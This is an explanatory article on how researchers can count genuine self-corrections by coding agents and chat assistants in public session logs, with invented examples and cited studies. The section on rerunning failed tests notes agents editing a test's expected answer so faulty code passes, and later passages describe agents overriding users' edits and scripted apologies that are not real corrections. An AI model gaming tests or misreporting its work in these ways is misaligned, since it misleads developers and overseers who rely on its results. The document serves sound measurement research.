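# Measuring self-correction in real coding-agent and chat transcripts

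## What counts as self-correction, and what a transcript records

An AI model self-corrects when it removes an error it made earlier in the same session. For example, a chat assistant might withdraw a false claim, or a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer) might undo a bad edit. Researchers usually test self-correction on problems with known answers. They can now also study it in ordinary work, using public collections of real sessions, if they can decide what to count.

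In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to make a date-reading function accept week numbers such as "2026-W14". The agent reads the file, rewrites the function and runs the project's tests. Two invoice-export tests fail because the new function returns a date with a time attached, while the old one returned only a date. The agent writes "Wait, I broke the invoice export", edits the function to return only a date, and reruns the tests, which pass. It ends by telling the developer that week numbers now work and all tests pass.

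The whole exchange, from the request to the closing message, is a session, and its stored record is the transcript. Each time the agent read a file, edited one or ran the tests, it made a tool call, which is an action taken through software. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the scaffold, carries out the tool calls, passes the results back to the model and records what happened. The closing message is the final report. In this example the final report is true but doesn't mention the broken export, so someone who read only that message would count no correction.

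### Starting a repair and carrying it out

Researchers studying human conversation faced the same counting problem decades earlier. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) used recordings of everyday talk to distinguish starting a repair from carrying it out. The same person may do both, as when a speaker says "this year" and immediately adds "I mean this quarter". In another recording, Dan confirms that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was." Roger started that repair and Dan carried it out. A speaker can also start a repair that the listener carries out, as when the speaker gropes for a man's first name and the listener supplies it. Sometimes the listener does both, as when one speaker describes a group as "playing around" and the other corrects this to "fooling around".

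Schegloff and his co-authors count Dan's answer as self-correction because Dan corrected his own words. They found that when a listener starts a repair, the original speaker overwhelmingly finishes it, even when the listener clearly knew the right word. By that definition, a coding agent that fixes a page after the user complains would be self-correcting, and so would one that catches the fault on its own. Research on models needs to distinguish these cases, so a fix made in response to a complaint is a *prompted* correction. A correction is *spontaneous* if neither a person nor a supervising program asked for it.

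The same paper uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because people sometimes repair utterances that contain no audible error and leave audible errors alone. Repairs can also fail, as when a speaker starts over several times and gives up. Similarly, a coding agent can see that its edit broke something, try again and break it differently. That attempt is worth recording because the agent noticed the error, even though it left the code broken.

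Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, took single repairs apart. He had asked 53 Dutch speakers to describe patterns of coloured dots, and their descriptions contained 959 self-repairs. One of them, in English, runs "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". It has three parts:

- the original utterance, which contains the error ("red");
- an editing phase, which may contain an editing phrase ("or sorry");
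- the repair proper, which replaces the error ("straight on black").

The editing phrase turned out to be a poor guide to the rest. In 42% of the repairs there was none. In another 17% the speaker stopped, said something like "uh", and then changed nothing at all. So a search for editing phrases would have missed about two repairs in five, and in roughly three in ten of the cases it did find, there would have been no change to see. (These are people describing dots in Dutch, so the percentages don't transfer to language models. The structure does.)

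"Wait, I broke the invoice export" is an editing phrase. The correction is the second edit, which restored the bare date. The phrase was neither necessary for that correction nor enough to fix the export. An editing phrase is at most a marker, an observable sign that a correction may be near, but it is still some evidence. In Levelt's data, 62% of the repairs of outright errors came with an editing phrase, compared with 28% of the repairs that only made a correct description more apt, and 17 of the 20 uses of "no" went with a wrong word.

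The second group, repairs for aptness, made up 30% of the corpus. For example, speakers replaced "a blue spot" with "a blue disc", although "a blue spot" was also correct. Coding agents often make similar changes. An agent that renames a variable for clarity or tidies working code has revised its work without correcting an error, but a count of rewritten lines would include these revisions.

### Four triggers

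Conversation has speakers and listeners. A coding session has something else besides, namely a machine that returns error messages to whoever runs a command. Four kinds of trigger therefore need separate labels, from most to least spontaneous:

- **No visible trigger.** The agent rereads its own edit and mends it, although nothing in the transcript since the edit pointed to a fault.
- **A tool error or failed test.** A command that the agent ran returns an error, as in the invoice example.
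- **A supervising program.** Software that watches the agent sends it back to work. It might be a second model that reviews each edit and returns objections.
- **A user's objection.** The developer writes that the export is broken, rejects the change or stops the agent midway.

A correction is spontaneous if it has no visible trigger or follows a tool error or failed test. It is prompted if it follows an objection from a user or a supervising program.

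An agent's repair can be called spontaneous even when it follows a test error that gives the file name and line number, because the agent chose to run the test and nobody told it to act on the result. But it is fair to object that the agent hardly detected the error itself. A study that combines such repairs with corrections that have no visible trigger can't measure unaided error detection, so researchers interested in that should look only at the second kind.

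Whether a fix counts as self-correction also depends on how the agent learns of the fault. If the developer runs the failing test and pastes the output into the chat, the correction is prompted, even though the agent would have seen the same output by running the test itself. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) call such a message a failure report, one of their three kinds of pushback. The other two are corrections, in which the user redirects the agent or adds missing information, and rejections, in which the user refuses or undoes its work. Fixes are harder to classify when a scaffold runs tests automatically after every edit. A workable rule is to treat the scaffold's message as a tool result if it contains only test output, and as a request from a supervising program if it includes an instruction to make a change, such as "fix these failures before you continue".

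The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that the model changes to right ones, and it can vary widely depending on which corrections count as self-correction. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors that it could have corrected. It corrects 6 with no visible trigger, 90 after a failed test, 4 after a supervising program flags a problem and 50 after the user does. The rate is 3% if only the first group counts, 48% if corrections after failed tests also count, 50% with those prompted by the supervising program added, and 75% with all four groups.

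Timing is a further complication, because a user may object before the agent has had a chance to correct itself. Schegloff and colleagues observed that listeners tend to hold back for a moment, which gives the speaker the first chance to make the repair. Users of coding agents may not wait. If a developer objects ten seconds after a bad edit, we can't tell whether the agent would have caught the mistake on the next test run. Impatient users would therefore lower the rate of spontaneous correction even if the model stayed the same.

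Triggers also differ in how much information they give about the problem. A listener who says only "Huh?" signals that something went wrong, while one who repeats part of the sentence, as in "All the what?", also identifies the problem word. In a coding session, an error message often locates the fault more precisely than a user who writes "still broken". The four triggers are ordered by who asked for the change, not by difficulty.

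Not every objection points to an error. A user may redirect an agent whose work was fine because the user has had a better idea, and the rewrite that follows is not a correction. This matters in practice because Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user pushes back and tells them to reimplement something.

### What real sessions add, and what they lack

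In a constructed test, the experimenter knows the right answer because they planted a bug or picked a problem with a known solution. Each planted error is an opportunity, meaning a known error that the model could still have corrected, and the correction rate is the number of corrected errors divided by the number of opportunities. These tests are artificial because a planted bug may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself, and because the task usually arrives complete, whereas developers tend to refine their requests as they see what the agent produces. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, make a related complaint about benchmark runs, in which no real developer takes part.

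Records of real use don't have these faults. The tasks are whatever people needed done, and in SWE-chat the most common specific request is for help in understanding existing code, which benchmarks built around writing patches leave out. Nobody staged the errors. A model is also less likely to take the session for a test, which matters if models check their work more carefully when they seem to be under examination. (Less likely is as far as one can go: a model may mistake a small, tidy repository for an exercise.)

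Real sessions usually lack an answer key, and research on speech shows how hard it is to count missed corrections without one. Levelt knew what each pattern looked like, so he could check every colour name in 2,809 descriptions. He found 218 wrong names that the speaker had repaired and 254 that the speaker had let stand, a repair rate of 46%. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025), in *SPACER*, had no answer key for the natural conversation they studied. They took 576 utterances in which the speaker had replaced a wrong word and 480 with no visible repair. They say that only tightly controlled studies can reliably identify the moments when a speaker could have made a correction and didn't. As a substitute, they showed readers the original wording and asked them to correct it. Readers changed a word in 45% of trials where the speaker had made a repair and in 22% of trials where the speaker had not.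 The readers agreed with one another only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their corrections therefore track speakers' repairs to some extent, but with a lot of noise.

Coding sessions fall between these two cases. The project's tests, the code the developer finally committed and the user's objections each provide a partial answer key. All three have gaps, but the gap in objections is a particular problem for measuring self-correction. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back, and they exclude cases in which the developer silently rejected the output or edited the code by hand. That design is reasonable for studying friction between people and agents, but it leaves out spontaneous corrections, in which the agent repairs an error before anyone complains.

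### Where the sessions come from

Two public sources supply most of the real coding sessions. One is SWE-chat, from a group at Stanford, which uses sessions logged with Entire.io, an open-source tool that developers install to record their agents' work. The tool saves transcripts to a separate branch of the project's repository, links them to commits, and records whether the human or the agent wrote each line of code. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories with this branch and convert the raw transcripts into tables.

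SWE-chat has grown fast, so any figure from it should be given with a release date. Its first release, in April 2026, covered 205 repositories. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of how agents use technical documents, used a copy dated 19 August with 5,851 sessions, which fits the size of that first release. By September, Baumann and colleagues had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with about 229,000 user prompts and two million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

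A SWE-chat record contains the user's prompts, the agent's replies, the tool calls with their results, the number of tokens used (the units of text a model processes) and, where the agent supports it, the transcripts of helper agents it started. This is enough to replay an agent's file edits in order. Records don't include images, so if a user reports a failure with a screenshot, only the text of the message is kept. SWE-chat also omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely.

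SpecStory is a developer tool that exports chat histories from Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and similar products as timestamped text files. The files go into a folder of the project, and if the project is public, anyone can find them through GitHub's code search. Several groups have done so:

- *Programming by Chat* (2026) collected 11,579 sessions from assistants built into code editors, in March 2026, and analysed only the users' messages.
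- Tang and colleagues searched again at the end of April, included agents that run in a terminal, and obtained 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories.
- *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) gathered 13,360 sessions from 1,356 repositories and joined them to each project's full development history.

These crawls collected the same kind of public file and very probably overlap, so adding their totals would probably count some files twice. Tang's group did add 5,785 SWE-chat sessions to its own, for a total of 20,574, after checking that the two sets shared no repository names.

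SpecStory files contain prompts, replies and traces of tool calls, but less detail than SWE-chat records. They don't record which model was used. Early exports also omit the agent's name, which leaves about 70% of the editor sessions in Tang's data unlabelled. Some tool-call traces are missing too. If the log omits a failed test, the repair that followed will seem to have had none of the four triggers.

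Thinking text, the reasoning that many models write before they reply or act, is the least complete part of these records. SWE-chat has it for about 6,600 sessions, a little over a third. Even then, it may be a summary that the model's provider supplies in place of the original. An agent may draft a faulty edit in its thinking, notice the fault and write only the corrected version to the file. A researcher without the thinking text would see only the correct edit and couldn't count the correction. Levelt had the same problem with speakers who said "uh" and changed nothing. He could almost never tell what they had been about to fix, and made little use of those cases. Sessions with and without thinking text need separate correction rates.

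The main public corpora for chat assistants are WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and two collections of developers' conversations, DevGPT and CodeChat. *Programming by Chat* traces DevGPT to ChatGPT and CodeChat to WildChat. These corpora are mostly text, with few actions to check it against, so a correction in them is nearly always a withdrawn or amended claim, and whoever reads the log has to decide whether the first claim was wrong.

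## Counting corrections in the record of actions

In a coding session, unlike in most chats, a researcher can check what happened, for example that an edit broke two tests and the agent then reverted it. Reading thousands of sessions by hand would take too long, so researchers write rules that a program can apply. These rules require a consistent name for each action, the contents of the files after each step, and the result of each test.

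### Reducing tool calls to a few types

One agent may change a file with an editing tool and another with a shell command, and their scaffolds store logs in different formats. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, converted 31,779 trajectories, each the ordered steps of one agent run, from five agent frameworks into one format. The format lists each step's command, the files touched, the tests run, the size of the edit and any error. A program compared every converted trajectory with its raw log, and the researchers also checked 20 by hand and found no mistakes.

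The next step is to sort the calls by type. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used fixed rules to sort 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat into six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. These types were enough for comparing agents' actions with their reports, but they are too coarse for counting corrections. "Execute" covers tests, builds and every other command, so the types alone aren't enough to tell whether an agent reran a failed test.

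*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions into nine types and uses a separate rule to pick out validation commands such as test runs. It reports a passing validation command in only 1.4% to 4.4% of tasks, depending on the agent. That looks too low for agents that solved 64% to 78% of those tasks, so the rule may be missing many successful test runs. Anyone who relies on such a rule should check a sample by hand.

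A command's name can also be misleading. For example, `cat` normally displays a file, but it writes one when its output is redirected to a file. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore uses an LLM judge (a language model that labels transcripts in place of a human reader) to label each action by its purpose. The judge counts an action as a test only if it calls a real test framework, and it labels running the agent's own script as a separate type. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 154,000 trajectories, similarly separates the project's own tests from "scratch" tests that the agent writes for itself.

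A command that ends normally usually returns an exit code of 0, but other codes don't always mean that something broke. For example, a text search that finds nothing returns 1. Gupta and colleagues have their judge mark such cases as benign, and they treat a test run that reports failures the same way, since the testing tool worked. That makes sense for counting broken tool calls, but a failed test is the most useful result in the log for counting corrections, so tool errors and test failures should go in separate fields.

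Six types of step are enough for the rules below: read, edit, restore, test, run a throwaway script, and other. The record of each step must also include the file touched, the names of any tests, the result, and whether the agent or the user acted.

### Turning a run into a graph

A list of typed steps still hides repetition. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, made it visible by turning trajectories into graphs. They ran two open-source scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests to check the fixes. That gave them 4,000 trajectories, which a program processed as follows:

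1. It splits any command that bundles several actions.
2. It makes one node for each distinct action, meaning an action type with its arguments. If the agent repeats the action exactly, the program reuses the node.
3. It draws an arrow from each action to the next. Other arrows link a directory to its files and a file to its blocks of code.
4. It assigns each action to a phase: localisation (finding the faulty code), patching, validation or general. A test run before the first patch counts as localisation, and the same test run afterwards counts as validation.

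In one of their examples, SWE-agent with the model Devstral worked on a Django issue. The agent found the file, wrote a test, made several edits, repeated an edit that had failed, reopened the file, edited a different part, ran its test and submitted the patch. The graph shows the repeated edit as a node with an arrow to itself, and the reopened file as an arrow back to an earlier node. Written as phases, the run is L₅P₅LPV, which means five localisation actions, five patching actions, one more of each, and one validation.

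An obvious place to look for corrections is where an agent returns from validation to patching, although the graph doesn't track what the files contain. If an agent replaces "a" with "b" and later "b" with "a", the graph has two different nodes, even though the second edit restores the original file.

A researcher has to rebuild the files to catch that. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), researchers start from the original files, apply the logged edits in order, and record which step last wrote each line. They discard any trajectory whose rebuilt files don't exactly match the submitted patch, and 96.7% of their SWE-bench Verified trajectories pass. A smaller share of real sessions will probably pass, because developers sometimes edit files by hand while the agent is working.

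### Reverting an edit

An agent reverts an edit when it undoes its own change by returning code to an earlier state. Let x(t) be the content of a block of code after step t. Step t is a revert if x(t) differs from x(t − 1) but equals x(s) for some earlier step s, and the agent made the change that was undone. Blocks need checking as well as whole files, because an agent may undo one edit in a file and keep three others.

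This rule covers a restore command such as `git checkout`, an inverse replacement, and retyping the old code by hand. Shu and colleagues' looser rule labels a write "reverted" when a later write to the same file overwrites it. That label would also apply when an agent replaces a draft with something new, so their "reverted" share can't be used to count reverts in the narrower sense.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) gives two counts for whole code elements and treats both as measures of wasted work. The first is the number of elements deleted at each turn that were not in the original code, summed over all turns: Σ |N⁻(t) \ N(0)|, where N⁻(t) is the set deleted at turn t and N(0) is the original set. The second is the number of elements that were present, then absent, then present again. The second count would include a function that an agent deleted by mistake and then restored, even though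 restoring it corrected an error.

Several kinds of revert are not corrections:

- **Debug prints and throwaway files.** An agent that adds a print statement to inspect a value always meant to delete it. The rule should skip lines that only print or log, unless they caused a failure themselves, and files that the agent created only for its own checks. Such files can add a lot of noise. When Gupta and colleagues collected successful patches, about 31% of the changed lines came from files that were in neither the original code nor the benchmark's own fix.
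- **Reverts that the user asked for.** If the latest user message asks for the old version back, the revert is either a prompted correction or a change of plan.
- **Reverts of someone else's work.** In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users change the code during the task, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's edit in 90% of trajectories and Claude Opus 4.8 in 80%. Those agents may have been right, but they weren't correcting themselves. The rule has to know who wrote each line.
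- **Temporary reverts.** An agent may set its changes aside, run a test to see whether it failed before the edit, and bring the changes back. If the same code returns and the agent only read files or ran tests in between, the revert was an experiment.
- **Formatting.** Running both versions through the same code formatter before comparing them removes most of these cases.

If a command that resets the whole project undoes ten edits, it should count as one revert with ten edits attached. Such commands seem to be rare in real use. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of calls matched their pattern for irreversible commands, which also covers forced pushes and recursive deletes.

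### Rewriting recent lines

An agent often fixes a mistake by editing the faulty lines again, without going back to an earlier version. The marker for this kind of correction is an edit to lines that the agent recently wrote. Detecting such edits requires a history of who wrote each line and when, plus a cutoff for what counts as recent.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* attributes each block to the latest step that changed it. If an agent writes a block while debugging and revises it while fixing the bug, the block is attributed to the fixing step. This works for a study of final patches, but a study of corrections also needs the earlier version, which contained the error.

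*Your Wish Is My Commit* measures rewriting as the share of a turn's changed elements that the agent had already changed in an earlier turn. A high value can mean that the agent keeps getting the same function wrong, or that it is building a long function piece by piece, as many programmers do. Renaming a variable or adding a comment also raises the value.

Shu and colleagues try to separate these cases by comparing each run with a successful reference run on the same task. They flag a rapid rewrite when an agent writes to a file and overwrites or reverses what it wrote within three steps, but only if the reference run contains no such rewrite. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. When they replaced one successful run with another, their rating of edit stability changed in 22.1% of comparisons, while their rating of file selection changed in only 0.69%. Real sessions usually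 have no second run of the same task to compare against.

A rewrite by itself is weak evidence of a correction. It becomes a candidate correction if an error or failed test came between the two versions and the new version changes the lines involved. Without a visible trigger, someone has to read both versions and decide whether the first was wrong. Skipping those cases would miss the corrections that the agent made unaided. Rewrites that follow a user's objection, which are common in SWE-chat, belong with prompted corrections.

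### Rerunning a failed test

The most useful of the four markers is a failed test followed by a relevant change and a rerun of the same test, because it includes a result. If the rerun passes, the agent has probably repaired something; otherwise, it has only attempted a repair.

The rule should match tests by name rather than by command, because an agent may run the whole suite, see two failures and then rerun only the file that contains them. A change is relevant if it affects code that the test uses, so an edit to the README doesn't count. The error message often lists some of the files involved, and the test's imports list others.

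Some tests are supposed to fail at first. Agents often write a small test that reproduces a reported bug, confirm that it fails, fix the bug and run the test again. This is ordinary repair work, not self-correction, because the bug was in the project before the agent arrived. The same applies when an agent writes a new test before the feature it checks. A baseline run settles most of these cases, since the agent didn't cause a test failure that occurred before its first edit. If the log has no baseline run, the researcher can run the test on the original code.

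Identical retries are easy to remove, since nothing relevant changed between the two runs, but keeping them in a separate list helps identify flaky tests, which pass or fail at random on the same code. If a test fails at random one time in five, it will pass on the run after a failure 80% of the time, even if the agent's edit did nothing, and a simple rule would count a correction. The rule should exclude any test that has both passed and failed on identical files. If the log contains only one failure and one pass, with an edit in between, the researcher can check for flakiness by rebuilding the earlier files and running the test ten times.

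An agent can also make a test pass by changing the test. Sometimes that is right, because the test was out of date. Sometimes the agent has only altered the expected answer to match its faulty code, and the error is still there. Running the original version of the test on the new code shows which tests need a closer look. (A missing software package can cause failures too, and installing it repairs the environment, not an edit.)

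### Abandoning an approach

An agent abandons an approach when it gives up on a failed solution and tries a different one for the same problem. A program can't easily judge whether two solutions are different, so this rule needs more conditions than the others. The log should show a failure after the first edit, the first edit should later be removed or unused, and the new edit should address the same failed test or request. The two edits should also share few changed lines or be in different functions.

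Gupta and colleagues merge two successful patches as near-duplicates if the patches share at least 90% of all the lines changed in either patch. Patches that share fewer lines can still implement the same idea with different variable names, so a study of abandoned approaches would need a lower threshold, set by comparing it with human judgements on a sample.

The most common false positive is an agent moving on to the next part of the task. Another is a change of direction that the user requested. Searching in the wrong place is more debatable. In one of Liu and colleagues' trajectories, the agent opened a directory called `postgres`, went back up and found the right file in `postgresql`. It realised its mistake, but it had not put an error into the code. Counting such detours as code corrections would inflate the total, so they need a separate count.

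A count of corrections also has to account for failed edit commands. Many editing tools replace one exact string with another, and if the old string isn't in the file, the command fails and nothing changes. Liu and colleagues call this StrNotFound and trace it mostly to formatting problems or small differences in the text. When the agent quotes the string correctly on its next try, it has corrected its command rather than an error in the code.

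UnresolvedRetry is the pattern in which several edits to the same file fail in a row and none succeeds later. In one example, SWE-agent with Devstral tried to replace text in `utils.py` 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. Counting each new attempt as a change of approach would give 182 changes for this run, even though it fixed nothing.

This problem has become less common. *RepoLaunch* (2026) compares the share of failed runs in which the agent got stuck in a loop of edits and errors. It was 23.4% for GPT-4 in the original SWE-agent paper and under 4% for the newer models tested. The benchmarks differed, so the size of the drop is only approximate.

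### Repair or dithering

Liu and colleagues' pattern for reverts is EditReversion, in which an agent undoes a successfully applied edit. To find their patterns, they took 15% of the graphs, half from solved and half from unsolved issues, and read the stretches they had flagged as suspicious. They identified nine patterns, four in localisation and five in patching, then searched all 4,000 graphs for them. They classify all nine as signs of inefficient or regressive behaviour. The patching patterns were less frequent in solved issues, and StrNotFound and EditReversion stood out in unsolved ones.

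The paper's example of EditReversion could also be read as a correction. SWE-agent with the model DeepSeek-V3 edited `transform.py` at step 14, tests failed at steps 15 and 16, and the agent restored the original file at step 17. This was less efficient than getting the edit right the first time, but it removed a broken edit that another run might have left in place.

Issue difficulty could explain the link between reverts and unsolved issues. Hard issues lead to more bad edits, which give an agent more to undo, so reverts would be more frequent in unsuccessful runs even if every revert improved the code. These patterns also don't always go with failure. Claude Sonnet 4 showed more of the localisation patterns than the weaker models in the study, but it solved more issues.

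To tell repair from dithering, a researcher has to look at the steps around the revert. An agent is repairing its work if it makes edit X, sees a test fail, restores the file, and then makes edit Y, which passes the test. If it makes edit X, restores the file, and does both again without running anything between changes, I would call that dithering, because it has learned nothing new along the way. A single revert with no test before or after it is ambiguous, and should stay in an "unclear" category unless someone can establish that the edit was wrong.

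The question is easier to answer with reference solutions. Gupta and colleagues ran 21 models five times on each benchmark task and used the successful patches as references. At each step, they measured the distance between the code and the closest reference patch, which is 1 when the code has none of the patch's changed lines and 0 when it has all of them. An agent backtracks when this distance rises above the lowest value it has reached. On SWE-bench Verified, average backtracking peaked at 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.014 for Claude Opus 4.6, yet the two models solved the same share of tasks.

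This distance captures only the loss of good code. Wrong lines don't raise it, so an agent that makes a bad edit and then removes it shows no backtracking. Backtracking appears when an agent deletes a correct fix, and the researchers saw runs that reached a correct solution and later left it. The measure is therefore better at finding false corrections than real ones, but even there it can mislead. In one Gemini 3.1 Pro run, the agent deliberately reverted a change, uncovered a second bug and went on to solve the task.

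There is some evidence that repetitive loops are wasteful. Liu and colleagues built a monitor that warns SWE-agent when it is looping, stalling or skipping a phase such as validation. They tried it on 86 tasks in which these problems had persisted across repeated runs. With the monitor, the share of tasks solved rose from 11.8% to 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1, from 8.7% to 21.7% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 10.9% to 17.8% for Devstral. The comparison somewhat favours the monitor, because a task counted as solved without it only if every repeated run solved it.

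Any correction that follows the monitor's warning is prompted. When the monitor detects a loop, it also drops the agent's latest step from the trajectory, so the mistake may be missing from the record.

### A ten-step example

In this invented log, a developer asks an agent to stop a library program from charging late fees for Sundays. Both edits are in `fees.py`.

| Step | Action | Result | Naive rule | Full rule |
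|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the 14 tests | All pass | | Baseline |
| 2 | Read `fees.py` | | | |
| 3 | Edit `late_days()` to skip Sundays | | | |
| 4 | Run the 14 tests | 2 fail | | Error found |
| 5 | Restore `fees.py` | | Revert | Error removed |
| 6 | Add a debug print to `charge()` | | | |
| 7 | Run a short script | Prints the number of days | | |
| 8 | Edit `charge()` to subtract Sundays | | | New approach |
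| 9 | Run the 14 tests | All pass | | Repair confirmed |
| 10 | Remove the debug print | | Revert | Excluded |

The two tests failed because the program also uses `late_days()` to decide whether a reader may renew a book. A naive rule that counts every removal of the agent's own code as a revert gives two reverts, at steps 5 and 10. The full rule excludes step 10 because the removed line only printed a value and caused no failure.

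The remaining steps contain three markers: a revert at step 5, a new approach at step 8 and a successful rerun at step 9. All three concern the same error, so the full rule counts them as one correction. The agent removed the error at step 5 by restoring the file to the version that had passed every test at step 1. The rerun at step 9 shows that the second approach avoids the same error. The correction is spontaneous, and a failed test triggered it.

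### Choosing a denominator

A count of corrections means little without a denominator. For example, two hypothetical agents each complete the same 100 tasks, one per session. For simplicity, each failed test exposes one error, and the agents correct only errors that a test has exposed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors made | 160 | 90 |
| Failed tests | 150 | 50 |
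| Errors corrected | 120 | 45 |
| Corrections per session | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 20 | 22.5 |
| Corrections per failed test | 80% | 90% |
| Corrections per opportunity | 75% | 50% |

Agent A has the higher correction rate per session and per opportunity, and Agent B has the higher rate per tool call and per failed test. Agent B responds well to failed tests, but its tests miss 40 of its 90 errors, while Agent A's miss only 10 of 160. The rate per opportunity is the best measure of how reliably an agent corrects itself because it includes these missed errors, which the rate per failed test leaves out. However, it doesn't show which agent leaves better code. The agents end with similar numbers of uncorrected errors, 40 for Agent A and 45 for Agent B.

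Real data can produce the same kind of reversal. Shu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode. In the median task, 3.3% of actions failed in Claude Code and 4.4% in OpenCode, so OpenCode looks worse per action. But Claude Code made 25 tool calls in the median task and OpenCode 16.5. Multiplying the figures gives about 0.8 failed actions per task for Claude Code and 0.7 for OpenCode. (Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, and the gap is small.)

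Even the length of a run depends on the unit. In the same study, OpenAI's Codex used 24 steps and 41 tool calls in the median task, while OpenCode with the model GLM-5 used 33 of each. Codex's runs were shorter in steps but longer in tool calls, so correction rates per step and per tool call could rank the two agents differently.

Counts per session are also affected by run length, since longer runs leave more room for both errors and repairs. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites a study of three agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. Task difficulty may explain much of that gap. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 trajectories and found that the link between length and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty. Comparisons of counts per session should therefore use agents that faced the same tasks, or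 at least tasks of similar difficulty.

"Per failed test" also needs a definition. In the library example, one bad edit made two tests fail. Dividing one correction by two failed tests gives 50%, although the agent fixed everything it had broken. Counting failures that share a cause as one failure gives 100%. If the log doesn't show the cause, a reasonable substitute is to group all the new failures in the first test run after an edit.

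Opportunities for correction are the hardest denominator to count, because real sessions don't come with a full list of the agent's errors. A researcher can build a partial list from tests, commits and users' objections, after checking that the agent made each error and still had a chance to fix it. Failures that an agent dismisses as irrelevant belong on the list if its own edit caused them. The list will still miss errors that nobody noticed, and since agents rarely correct those, the correction rate will probably be too high. Sessions with no known error have no correction rate, and entering them as zeros would penalise the agents that made the fewest mistakes.

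## Telling a real correction from a form of words

Rerunning a test can confirm a repair whatever the agent writes, but the agent's words alone are harder to judge. "Wait, let me double-check" may come just before a repair, or the model may write it after most answers.

A genuine correction meets five conditions:

1. There was an error, and something other than the model's own words shows it.
2. The model's words or actions pick out that error.
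3. Something changes.
4. The change removes the error.
5. Similar wording is much rarer where there was no error.

In an invented example, a user asks how many days there are from 28 February to 3 March 2028, and an assistant answers three. The right answer is four, because 2028 is a leap year. If the assistant then adds "Wait, 2028 is a leap year, so it's four days", the correction meets all five conditions, provided the assistant seldom makes similar remarks after right answers.

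Now suppose the question was about 2027. The first answer, three, is right, but the assistant adds, "Sorry, I forgot the leap day, so it's four." This sounds just as much like a correction, and a reader who took the apology as proof of an error would count it as one. Checking a calendar would show that the first answer was right. In coding sessions, the reader can check test results and the original code instead.

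For 2028, the assistant might answer three and add "Please check these dates before you book." The advice is sensible, but it would suit any answer, so it doesn't pick out the missing leap day. The same condition rules out lucky repairs, such as an agent deleting the faulty line by chance while tidying a file. An agent can meet the condition without saying anything. If a test fails and the agent edits only the faulty line, the edit itself picks out the error.

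If a model wrongly answers "three days" because it missed a leap year, a follow-up of "Wait, let me check for a leap year. Yes, three days" raises the right issue but leaves the answer unchanged. With "Wait, it's a leap year, so five days", the model changes its answer, but the new one is also wrong. A search for "wait" would find both replies, and checking only whether the answer changed would still count the second as a correction.

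Finally, the assistant may write "Let me check for a leap year" after every question about dates, even those about June. The phrase is then scripted hedging, which is wording of doubt or apology that appears about as often whether or not there was an error. A single reply doesn't show how often the assistant uses the phrase elsewhere, so detecting it requires comparing many replies. Comparing replies also guards against luck, since a model that revisits every answer and changes a few at random will sometimes correct an error.

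### Repairs and damage

A model that reviews its work can make right answers wrong as well as fix wrong ones. The correction rate, C, covers only wrong outputs, so a study also needs the false-correction rate, F, which is the share of right outputs that the model changes to wrong ones. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the same two measures in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* and call F the misjudgment rate.

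A small F can still do a lot of damage, because a good model has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers if C is 40% and F is 8%:

| | 20% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 50 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 80 | 20 |
| Right answers | 800 | 950 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 64 | 76 |
| Repairs as a share of these changes | 56% | 21% |
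| Right answers after revision | 816 | 894 |

In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the model repairs pC of all outputs and spoils (1 − p)F. The share of these changes that repair an error is therefore

pC / (pC + (1 − p)F).

With the same C and F, revision slightly improves the results of a model that is wrong 20% of the time and worsens those of a model that is wrong 5% of the time. Repairs and damage balance when p = F/(C + F), which here means one answer in six is wrong.

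Tie and colleagues measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two existing correction methods. With CoVe, in which the model re-examines its answer using only what it already knows, C was 40.8% and F was 7.5%. With RARR, which also lets it consult outside sources, C was 47.1% and F was 4.5%. (Both methods make the model check its answer, so these are prompted corrections.)

They conclude that the methods correct errors effectively with little misjudgment, but how true that is depends on the task. Before any correction, the model answered 32% of questions correctly on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 88% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Putting these accuracies and the CoVe rates for each benchmark into the formula gives a repair share of about 89% on GPQA but only 51% on HotpotQA, where CoVe would spoil almost as many answers as it repaired.

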